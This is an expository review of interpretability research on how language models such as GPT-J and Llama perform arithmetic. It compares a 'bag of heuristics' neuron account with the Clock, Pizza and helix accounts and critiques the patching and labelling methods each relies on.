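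### Operands to the last token, answer from the late layers

Earlier patching experiments had located the parts of a language model that matter for arithmetic. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, studied GPT-J and three other models with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters. They patched one MLP or attention layer at a time, at one token position, between questions with different operands. In GPT-J, the largest effects came from the first MLP at the operands' positions, and from attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20 at the last position.

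To test whether each of these components held the operands or the answer, Stolfo and colleagues also patched between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that holds only the answer has the same content in both, so patching it should change little. The MLPs in the second half of GPT-J, at the last position, accounted for 40% of the total MLP effect when the answers differed and 4% when they were the same. The effect of attention was about the same in both cases. The researchers concluded that attention brings the operands to the last token and that late MLPs there compute the answer.

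This site is fairly specific to calculation. The same MLPs accounted for only 9% of the effect when GPT-J had to repeat a number stated in the question, and 4% when it answered factual questions.

### The circuit in Llama3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues used shorter prompts, such as "226 - 68 =", each four tokens long with operands from 0 to 300. They left out solved examples, which might have brought in components unrelated to the calculation. For each of the four operations, they used 100 prompts that the model answered correctly to find the circuit and another 100 to test it.

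They patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, using a random prompt with a different answer as the source, and measured the effect with a score that Stolfo and colleagues had introduced, which simplifies to

$$E = \frac{1}{2} \left( \frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} \right) - 1$$

Here r is the correct answer, r′ is the answer to the source prompt, and P and P* are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. The score depends on ratios of probabilities, so a component can score highly without changing the model's answer. If a patch raises the probability of r′ from 0.1% to 1% and lowers the probability of r from 90% to 60%, the score is (10 + 1.5) / 2 − 1 = 4.75, although the model still answers correctly.

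In Llama3-8B, most MLP layors had a sizeable effect but very few attention heads did. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads took part in all four operations. One copies the first operand to the last position, another copies the operator, and the third copies the second operand. Each head passes on information about a single token. The circuit worked just as well when the researchers blocked all information that had reached that token from other positions.

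The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Faithfulness compares logits, so this doesn't mean that the circuit alone solves 96% of problems. For example, if the highest logit is 25 and the correct answer's logit is 24.25, or 97% of that, the model still gives a wrong answer.

Next, Nikankin and colleagues trained linear classifiers at every layer and position to identify the answer among 1,000 candidates. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards. They number layers from 0, so layer 16 is the seventeenth of 32.

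Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found the same boundary in the same model with three-digit addition. Patching the last token's residual stream after any of the first 16 layers never transferred the source problem's answer, while patching it after any later layer always did. Switching off attention from the eighteenth layer onwards left accuracy at 99.9% or higher, but switching it off from the seventeenth reduced accuracy to about zero.

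The head that Nikankin and colleagues found copying the first operand is in the seventeenth layer, so the two results are consistent. Once both operands have arrived, the MLPs do the rest of the computation at a single position. Yan's patches don't show that the answer exists as soon as the operands arrive, because patching in the operands alone would also transfer the answer.

### From layers to neurons

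Each late MLP contains thousands of neurons. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons one by one and found that few had a large effect. When they kept only the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer, about 1.5%, and replaced the others with their average activations, faithfulness remained high. This leaves 3,200 neurons for each operation across 16 layers.

Single neurons are a debatable unit of analysis because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for using them. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to explain how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, which a separate network extracts to be easier to interpret, were no smaller.

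The strongest neurons vary with the operation, and the sets for two operations shared, on average, 54% of their combined neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* reported a much smaller overlap between addition and subtraction, but it ranked neurons by how well they distinguish digits, while Nikankin and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the answer.

### What one neuron contributes to 226 − 68

Neuron 12439 in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68 it therefore favours 158 along with 30 other numbers, and other neurons have to distinguish 158 from the rest.

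Ignoring a final rescaling step, the neurons' contributions add up. If $h_n$ is the activation of neuron n and $w_n(r)$ is the amount by which its output vector raises the logit of the number r, all the neurons together add

$$\sum_n h_n \, w_n(r)$$

to the logit of r. The following table is an invented illustration with four rules, each of which adds one point to every number that fits it.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 130 and 160 | Even | Total |
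|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 159 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and the second range leaves only 158. No single rule identifies the correct answer, which wins by only one point. Removing any of the first three rules produces a tie, while removing the rule for even numbers changes nothing, because every number ending in 8 is even.

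Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron that raises the matching answers a direct heuristic. Other neurons respond to only one operand. One in layer 16 responds when the second operand ends in 8, as 68 does. Its output most strongly raises numbers such as 369, 271 and 761, which have no obvious connection with that pattern. The researchers call such neurons indirect heuristics and think that later layers often use their outputs. Neurons in the first MLP, which processes each number by itself, already respond to patterns such as numbers above 100 or numbers ending in 8.

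### Types of rule and how neurons got their labels

The researchers defined five types of rule after looking at plots of neurons' activations. The examples come from Llama3-8B.

| Type | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Sums from 240 to 270; raises 254, 255 and 253 most |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Differences divisible by 8; raises 192, 384 and 288 most |
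| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Sums with a 6 in the tens place; raises 164, 163 and 464 most |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | Differences of 0; raises 0 most |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

An automatic procedure then compared every important neuron with every rule. For example, 4,216 of the 45,451 subtractions with operands up to 300 and no negative result fit the rule "the result is between 150 and 180". The procedure took the 4,216 subtractions on which a neuron had the greatest effect and gave the neuron that label if at least 60% of them fit the rule. For direct heuristics, the effect was the neuron's activation multiplied by how much the neuron raises the correct answer's score. For indirect heuristics, it was the activation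 alone.

A neuron can have several labels. In Llama3-8B, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation received at least one.

Nikankin and colleagues chose the 60% threshold by manually estimating the number of wrong labels, but it is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron with random activations would reach about 9% for the range from 150 to 180, but about 50% for "the result is even", since half of all results are even. A neuron that responded only to results ending in 6 or 8, and was otherwise random, would reach about 62% and count as a detector of even results. The 91% therefore probably includes neurons that fit their labels only loosely.

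Arora and colleagues ran a separate search on addition in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored each neuron by how well its contributions separate sums with a certain property from other sums, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many neurons separated sums by their last digit, and one in layer 28 scored 0.998 for sums ending in 2. They found almost no neurons for remainders after division by the numbers from 2 to 9, except one for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5. Neurons for the tens digit were common but noisier, and the researchers suggest these may track the approximate size of the sum.

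This confirms the rules for last digits and size, but not those for more unusual remainders. Nikankin and colleagues' examples of the latter, such as a neuron for multiples of 13 in multiplication, come from other operations. These rules may therefore be real but unimportant for addition.

### Knocking out the rules

If the labels are right, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly harm problems that fit it. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 correctly answered prompts that fitted it and 100 that didn't, and set all the neurons with that label to zero. Accuracy on the prompts that fitted fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most rules, accuracy fell less on the other prompts.

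They say accuracy didn't fall further because some neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their rule, and because each answer also gets support from other rules, as in the invented example.

In the second experiment, the researchers listed the rules that each prompt fitted and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of neurons whose labels didn't apply to the prompt. The gap appeared in all four models and was larger in the Llama models than in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

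These results are good evidence that the labels identify neurons that matter for a particular problem. But the control neurons, whose rules don't apply to the problem, are probably almost inactive on that prompt, so setting them to zero changes little. A stricter control would remove neurons that are equally active on the prompt but have other labels.

The knockouts also provide little evidence about how the neurons work together, because removing the most relevant active neurons would break either a step-by-step procedure or a sum of independent rules.

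### Why some answers are wrong

Llama3-8B answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications correctly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts it got right with 50 it got wrong to test two possible explanations for the errors. The model might fail because too few rules applied to the problem, or because enough rules applied but their neurons didn't raise the correct answer enough.

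The prompts with wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, which rules out the first explanation for this sample. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower on those prompts, which fits the second. However, these neurons supply most of that logit, so saying they contributed less is close to restating the error.

The researchers did not report errors separately for problems that needed a carry or a borrow. That breakdown would have been more informative, since a set of partial rules should fail most often on those problems.

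### Rules during training

To check whether the rules replaced some earlier method, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B at intervals of 10,000 training steps. They started at step 23,000, the first copy they considered good at arithmetic, and continued to the end of training at step 143,000.

Neurons gradually acquired their final labels during training. In copies of the model from earlier in training, neurons that already had their final labels accounted for an average of 79% of the effect of all labelled neurons. The other labelled neurons had roles that later disappeared. In every copy, removing the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a prompt reduced accuracy to nearly zero. If the model had relied on a separate method early on, it should still have answered some prompts correctly.

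Pythia-6.9B is a weak basis for a general claim. At the end of training it answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly. Its 75% on division is less impressive than it looks, because half of the division problems have the answer 0. The knockout experiments used only problems that the model solved, so they describe how a model that is poor at arithmetic gets some answers right. They also don't cover the first 23,000 training steps.

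### What "neither algorithm nor memorisation" covers

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic using "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". The evidence against memorised sums is fairly strong, because the important neurons respond to broad groups of the 90,601 additions with operands up to 300. The researchers still describe the models' heuristic rules as memorised.

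The evidence against an algorithm is much weaker. Every operand and answer was a single token, so no carry had to pass from one token to another. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with one token per digit might work differently.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" also doesn't test for a carry. It includes no probe for whether the units of a sum reach 10, and no experiment that patches this information between problems. Its types of rule, which the paper says reflect human choices, include ranges, remainders and digit patterns but nothing like "the units column carries", so a neuron that responded to exactly those sums would not have had its own label.

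The range rules also need information equivalent to a carry or borrow. For example, 226 − 66 is 160 and 226 − 67 is 159, so a neuron with a sharp edge at 160 has to respond differently to two problems that differ only in the units digit. The model could compute a borrow first, or it could estimate the result closely enough not to need one. If the edges are blurred, several overlapping rules would have to place the answer in the right group of ten. The labels don't distinguish between these possibilities.

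The account also describes a more ordered process than the name "bag of heuristics" suggests. If indirect heuristics prepare input for later layers, the process has at least two stages. There could be many more, because the late MLPs act one after another on the same vector.

Whether the result counts as an algorithm depends partly on the level of description. A method is exact if it finds the last digit of a sum, estimates the sum to within 5 and picks the number nearest the estimate with that last digit, even when hundreds of imprecise neurons carry out each step.

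*Modular Arithmetic* proposes a similar reconciliation, in which heuristic neurons are fragments of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. For each place, the researchers selected the neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activations best distinguished the digits being added there. They copied one group's activations between problems without carries. For example, copying the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the second answer to 573. The model gave the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

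Among the neurons that best distinguished digits, one for even results belonged to the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. This supports the idea that the rules have some structure, although the researchers inspected only a small sample. About 60% of the neurons in an average layer belonged to one of the groups, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5%.

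A further test introduced a carry. Copying the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the units digit to 2. The answer should be 582 if the group also holds the carry and 572 if it doesn't. The probability of 572 rose much more. The result was the same for a carry from the tens to the hundreds.

The researchers concluded that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. The result is equally compatible with tens neurons that respond directly to the operands' units digits, without a separate carry signal. Either way, the tens digit doesn't get its carry from the neurons that produce the units digit.

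### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

If the rules are about numbers, a model should use the same neurons however a problem is worded. Stolfo and colleagues had found partial support for this in one layer of GPT-J. Of the 400 neurons with the largest effect on sums written in numerals, half were also among the top 400 for sums written in number words, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

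Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama 3 8B solved 97% of multiplications in code, but only 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons in the late MLPs by their effect on the answer, using 100 problems per operation that the model had solved. They selected 2,000 candidates per layer with a fast approximation, then patched each one individually to get the final ranking. The three formats overlapped most in their top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less further down the ranking, so the most important neurons were also the most often shared.

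The shared neurons accounted for most of the late MLPs' effect on the answers. When the researchers replaced all other neurons in those layers with their averages, faithfulness stayed close to the full model's for addition and subtraction, with the shared set drawn from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division required more neurons. Averaging out only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while averaging out the same number of random ones had little effect. The researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact, so these tests don't show whether the formats share the steps that identify the operands and bring them to the last position.

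The researchers also tried to repair calculations that a model solved in one format but failed in another, by copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers on problems written in symbols. For multiplication it corrected 80 to 85%, and copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

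Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format come from different activations in a shared circuit. The experiment is better evidence for the shared circuit than for the cause of the failures. Together, the copied neurons write most of the answer, so copying them from a correct run should produce the correct answer regardless of where the failed run went wrong. For example, the model might have misread the question or moved the wrong operand to the last position. Copying the activations of a few layers at a time could help locate the error.

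The researchers also applied the labelling procedure of Nikankin and colleagues separately in each format. In Llama 3 8B, the three formats shared 784 neurons for addition, of which 594 (about 76%) received a label. Of these, 54% had exactly the same types of label in all three formats. The figure was between 20% and 25% for the other three operations, and the average across all four was 31%.

These figures are far above the 1 to 5% that randomly shuffled labels produced, and many of the remaining neurons had some labels in common. But a neuron's labels can change with the format even when its effect on the answer doesn't, so the labels are a less stable description than the neurons themselves.

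Most labels for shared addition neurons describe the result. A neuron can respond to "the sum ends in 8" only if it or an earlier layer has combined the two operands, and the label doesn't explain how they were combined. Feucht and colleagues found layer 18 neurons whose responses rise and fall with the sum at fixed periods, which fits an account in which such neurons are parts of a rotation.

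## Addition by rotating circles: the Clock account

Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The hour hand starts at 300° and turns 90° to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where the 1 is. A language model could add in a similar way, because each wave in its number representations places the numbers around a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this method the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues had already described it in small transformers trained on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, as a clock does with 12.

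### Adding angles

On a circle of period T, the number a has the angle $\theta_a = 360° \times a / T$. The network stores the two coordinates of that point, $\cos\theta_a$ and $\sin\theta_a$, and not the angle itself. To find the point for a + b, it can use the identities

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

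Every term on the right multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other.

For the last digit of 27 + 58, the period is 10 and each step is 36°. The 7 is at 252° and the 8 at 288°, which add to 540°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 180°, the position of 5. In coordinates, 27 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 58 at (0.31, −0.95), and the angle-addition identities give (−1, 0), the point at 180°. The same calculation works on circles with other periods.

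| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 58 | Sum of the angles | Without full turns | Meaning for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 208.8° | 306° | 306° | 85 or 185 |

To turn the angles into an answer, the network gives each candidate c the logit

$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_T A_T \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

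where $A_T$ is the height of the wave with period T, and the angles in each term are those on that wave's circle. Every cosine is 1 at the correct answer, so the waves reinforce each other there and partly cancel elsewhere.

### Why no carry appears

In school addition, you would write the 5 and carry the 1. On the period-10 circle, the carry corresponds to the full turn in 540°, which is lost because 540° and 180° are the same direction.

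The tens digit comes from the period-100 circle, where neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart. The units digits 7 and 8 contribute 25.2° and 28.8°, or 54° together. A ten is 36°, so the units push the total past the next ten, and the tens digit becomes 8 instead of 7 without a separate carry step.

To read the whole number from this circle alone, the network would need the angle to within 1.8°. But once the short periods have fixed the last digit as 5, the remaining candidates are 5, 15, 25 and so on, which are 36° apart, so any error below 18° still gives the right number. This circle can't distinguish 85 from 185, so the model also needs something that grows with the number, such as the linear direction found in GPT-J.

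The following illustration shows the scores for 27 + 58 if all four waves had a height of 1.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 75 or 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 83 or 87 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 84 or 86 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

The wrong answers that score closest to the correct one are off by exactly 10, so a model that adds this way should make mostly errors of 10 when it is slightly imprecise.

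### Modular addition in a small transformer

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, the network's accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. The Clock mechanism formed gradually before the jump, which came as training removed the memorised answers.

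The network placed the 113 numbers on five circles, going round them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times respectively. On the first circle, consecutive numbers are 45° apart, but numbers that differ by 8 are only 3° apart. On the second, numbers that differ by 8 are 172° apart. The five circles together separate every pair of numbers well, which no single circle does.

Both the weights and the activations support the Clock account. The weights that turn MLP activations into logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. Along each direction, a single term in $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b)$ or $\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b)$ explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. Removing the circles' five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

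The method also extends to modular multiplication. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is $3^2 \times 3^3 = 3^5 = 243$, which is 17 modulo 113. Earlier studies had found a mix of all frequencies in such networks. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, ordered the numbers by exponent and found that 496 of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer each responded to a single frequency, whereas none did in the usual order. An analysis can therefore miss an algorithm by describing the inputs in the wrong way, and a study that finds only a collection of rules in the neurons may have done so.

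### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn circular embeddings without using the Clock algorithm. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention, which can multiply because its weights depend on the input and scale the information that passes through. The second had constant attention, which can only average the two inputs. Both learned circular embeddings, but they used different algorithms.

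The second network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For the last digits of 27 + 58, which are at 252° and 288°, the midpoint is at an angle of 270°, and doubling that gives 540°, as before. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice of the disc the midpoint is in. This needs absolute values, which an MLP computes easily, instead of products.

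The midpoint moves towards the centre when the two numbers are far apart, and the direction becomes harder to read. The formulas for the logit on one circle differ in exactly this respect:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left| \cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2} \right| \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

In the Pizza network, the logit of the correct answer depended on the difference between the two numbers being added. When the researchers kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network was only 33% accurate with one circle, because it failed on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle, but it was 91% accurate with three.

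Some of the networks they trained used neither method, and others ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general method. In both, each neuron is active for answers on one part of a circle. These answers are neighbours after rescaling by the neuron's frequency, though they may be far apart as ordinary numbers. The correct answer is the only one that lies in the active region for every frequency.

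They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a number's remainders after division by 2 and 5 determine its last digit. Their proofs, which assume that neurons follow sine waves, show that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their experiments on networks of one to four layers fitted that prediction. This matters for language models because a neuron of this kind, seen alone, looks just like a heuristic.

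### A helix in three language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, where every number is a single token. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They model the residual stream at a number's token as a combination of one straight line and several circles, which they call a generalised helix:

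$$h_a = C \, B(a)^\top, \quad B(a) = \left[ a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_k} \right]$$

A linear term combined with one circle traces a spiral that rises as it turns. The fit uses four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so nine numbers describe each operand: its value, plus a cosine and a sine for each circle. The matrix C, fitted by regression, maps these nine numbers into the model's activation space.

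To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum such as 27 + 58 and on another with a different first number. They then patched the first operand's state from the first run into the second and measured how much the logit of 85 rose. They also patched in the helix's reconstruction of that state and compared the effect with several baselines, including the nine directions along which the states varied most, found by principal component analysis, and a polynomial with nine terms.

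| Task | Actual state | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The figures are the rise in the correct answer's logit at the best layer. For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the actual state. Fitting it to numbers in a shuffled order removed the effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data. Removing the helix from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole state. On three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than the nine main directions, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways that matter more for those tasks.

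The researchers also tested why a model would use circles when it also represents numbers along a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations, which matched it almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), and added numbers using their positions on the line. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, because even small deviations from the line are large enough to make a number look like its neighbour. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

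### How GPT-J builds the answer

At the last token, where GPT-J produces its answer, a helix for the sum a + b fit the model's hidden state well. At some layers this helix, with nine parameters, fit better than 27 principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how the model arrives at the sum, layer by layer. GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0, with 16 attention heads each.

Twenty of the 448 heads account for about 84% of the heads' total effect. Eleven carry the helices of the two operands to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Five more, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, pass the helix for the sum to the output, and the remaining four do some of both.

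Most of the computation happens in the MLPs, in two stages. In layers 14 to 18, their outputs increasingly resemble the helix for the sum, and they affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the MLPs mostly read that helix and directly raise the logits of matching numbers.

Within these layers, about 1% of the model's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts, with the others replaced by their averages. The input to each of these neurons rose and fell with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers described each neuron's input with a formula that combined these waves with linear terms. Replacing the real inputs with the formulas' values kept roughly 75% of the performance.

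GPT-J's mistakes also fit the account. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. A model that drops carries would give answers 10 too low mainly when the units digits sum to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of that kind among several hundred such errors. They also found that the model's logits usually fall as the candidate number grows, which would explain why low errors are more common.

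### What remains open in the Clock account

Kantamneni and Tegmark show the helices for a and b going into the middle MLPs and the helix for a + b coming out, but they did not isolate the step in between, and they note that Nanda and colleagues could not either. They suspect that the network uses the trigonometric identities, but they have not found the products in it. The neuron formulas don't show how this step works, because they describe a neuron's input and the multiplication has to happen after that.

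This leaves open the possibility that GPT-J uses the Pizza algorithm, since its MLPs build the sum and a Pizza network also relies on its MLPs. Under the Pizza formula, the period-10 circle would contribute nothing when two digits differ by 5, as in 2 + 7, because they are exactly opposite on it. Parity would fail too, because the period-2 circle puts odd and even numbers at opposite ends. The Clock has neither problem. Zhong and colleagues checked how the correct logit depends on a − b, and the same test in a language model would help tell the two algorithms apart.

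The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Patching in a helix for the operand worked well, but the helix for the sum accounted for less of the effect than in the other two. The researchers think that Llama combines the Clock with other methods, perhaps because its MLPs are different. In GPT-J, each neuron computes one weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function. In Llama, each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through such a function, and multiplies the result by the other. This could let Llama's neurons do things that GPT-J's can't.

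The tests also cover only sums of two-digit numbers. In GPT-J, values along the main direction of variation jump at 100, which suggests the model stores three-digit numbers differently. Models that split numbers into digits, such as Gemma 2, would need another mechanism to combine the digits.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues studied the addition step in Llama-3.1-8B through questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary base-10 circles and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it also places the months on a circle of 12, where rotating August by six positions, as in the Clock account, would give February directly.

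The model's mistakes suggest that it does not add months on a 12-month circle, where passing December would be no harder than any other step. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, as in three months after June, but only 55% when the sum was larger. The researchers also found no 12-month circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although information about the answer was available there from layer 18.

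A trained search located the calculation by finding a few directions in the residual stream along which swapping activations between two questions changes the answer as predicted. Before the MLP in layer 18, these swaps worked in 93% of cases for the starting month and 98% for the number of months. After that MLP, swaps of the starting month mostly failed, and swaps along the directions for the answer worked instead.

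A search trained to make swaps succeed may find directions that the model doesn't normally use. The transfer between tasks is harder to explain that way. When the researchers patched the state of 6 + 8 into a month question, Llama tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. They also patched in the opposite direction, from month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October. Llama still produced the right sum in 63% of cases, so in those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

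### Twenty-eight neurons on six circles

The MLP in layer 18 adds the numbers using the 28 neurons mentioned earlier, grouped by period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a company blog post about the same work, describes each group as computing the sum modulo its period. For 6 + 8, the period-2 group gets 0, and the period-5 and period-10 groups both get 4.

Each neuron in a group outputs a vector in the plane of the group's circle, and the neuron's activation sets the vector's length. These vectors add up to one that points roughly to the angle of the correct sum, so no single neuron has to represent the answer.

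For month, weekday and hour questions, 17 of the 28 neurons use Llama's multiplication to combine two weighted sums, one that depends mainly on the starting point and one that depends mainly on the number of steps to add. One period-5 neuron, for example, has a strong first factor when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and a strong second factor when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The Clock identities require multiplying a function of one operand by a function of the other, but Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons' products add up to those identities. And in plain additions such as 6 + 8, both factors of every neuron respond to both operands.

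The account of the mechanism is also incomplete. With only these 28 neurons active in the layer, most new errors occurred when both operands were large, so the researchers probably left out neurons with long periods. They didn't study how later layers turn 14 into February.

Setting the circles to a chosen sum steered the answers only when the circles were about ten times their normal size. An intervention that large can overwhelm signals that would normally compete with it. The success of steering also varied by question: it worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire acknowledges the exaggerated magnitudes and calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

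### Algorithm or bag of heuristics?

*Addition in Four Movements (2025)* sorts earlier research into an algorithmic camp, which includes Kantamneni and Tegmark, and an opposing camp, which includes Nikankin and colleagues and explains answers by a bag of heuristics. The two groups' findings overlap more than this division suggests. To explain the models' answers, Nikankin and colleagues needed about 1.5% of the neurons in each late layer, and Kantamneni and Tegmark needed about 1% of all neurons in GPT-J. Both groups found neurons that respond periodically to the operands or the result. They studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and closely related versions of Llama.

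A neuron that is most active for sums ending in 2 and raises the logits of numbers ending in 2 fits both the heuristics account and the Clock account. It can be described as a rule about last digits or as a vector pointing to 72° on the period-10 circle. We can't determine which description is better from the neuron's label alone, because the accounts differ about how the neurons work together.

| Observation | Clock account | Bag of heuristics |
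|---|---|---|
| Nine helix coordinates replace most of an operand's state in addition | Expected, since the model rotates these coordinates | Compatible, since rules could read the same coordinates |
| Most of GPT-J's numerical errors are exactly 10 | Expected if the period-100 circle is imprecise | Compatible if rules for ranges are weaker than rules for last digits |
| Some neurons respond to results in one range, such as 150 to 180 | Needs an extra step in which later neurons turn angles into ranges | Expected |
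| Removing the neurons that match a problem breaks that problem | Expected, since those neurons point towards its answer | Expected |
| The helix fits multiplication and division less well | Needs other methods for these operations | Expected, with different rules for each operation |

For addition, the rules that neurons follow also tend to match the circles. Almost all the remainders that Arora and colleagues found in Llama's addition neurons were for division by 10, 2 or 5, which are periods the Clock uses. A bag of unrelated rules could have used other remainders, though training on decimal numbers would favour these with or without the Clock.

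Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Queloz and Beckmann's philosophical paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the circuit in Llama as a general and reliable algorithm, and treats this as a reason to trust the model on new sums. It also points out that the circuit consists of parallel calculations, each ambiguous by itself. McCracken and colleagues would count such a collection as a single algorithm if the neurons' active regions follow a common rule, while Nikankin and colleagues see each neuron's pattern as a separate rule. The distinction matters for trust because, on the month questions, a correct sum in layer 18 didn't prevent wrong answers.

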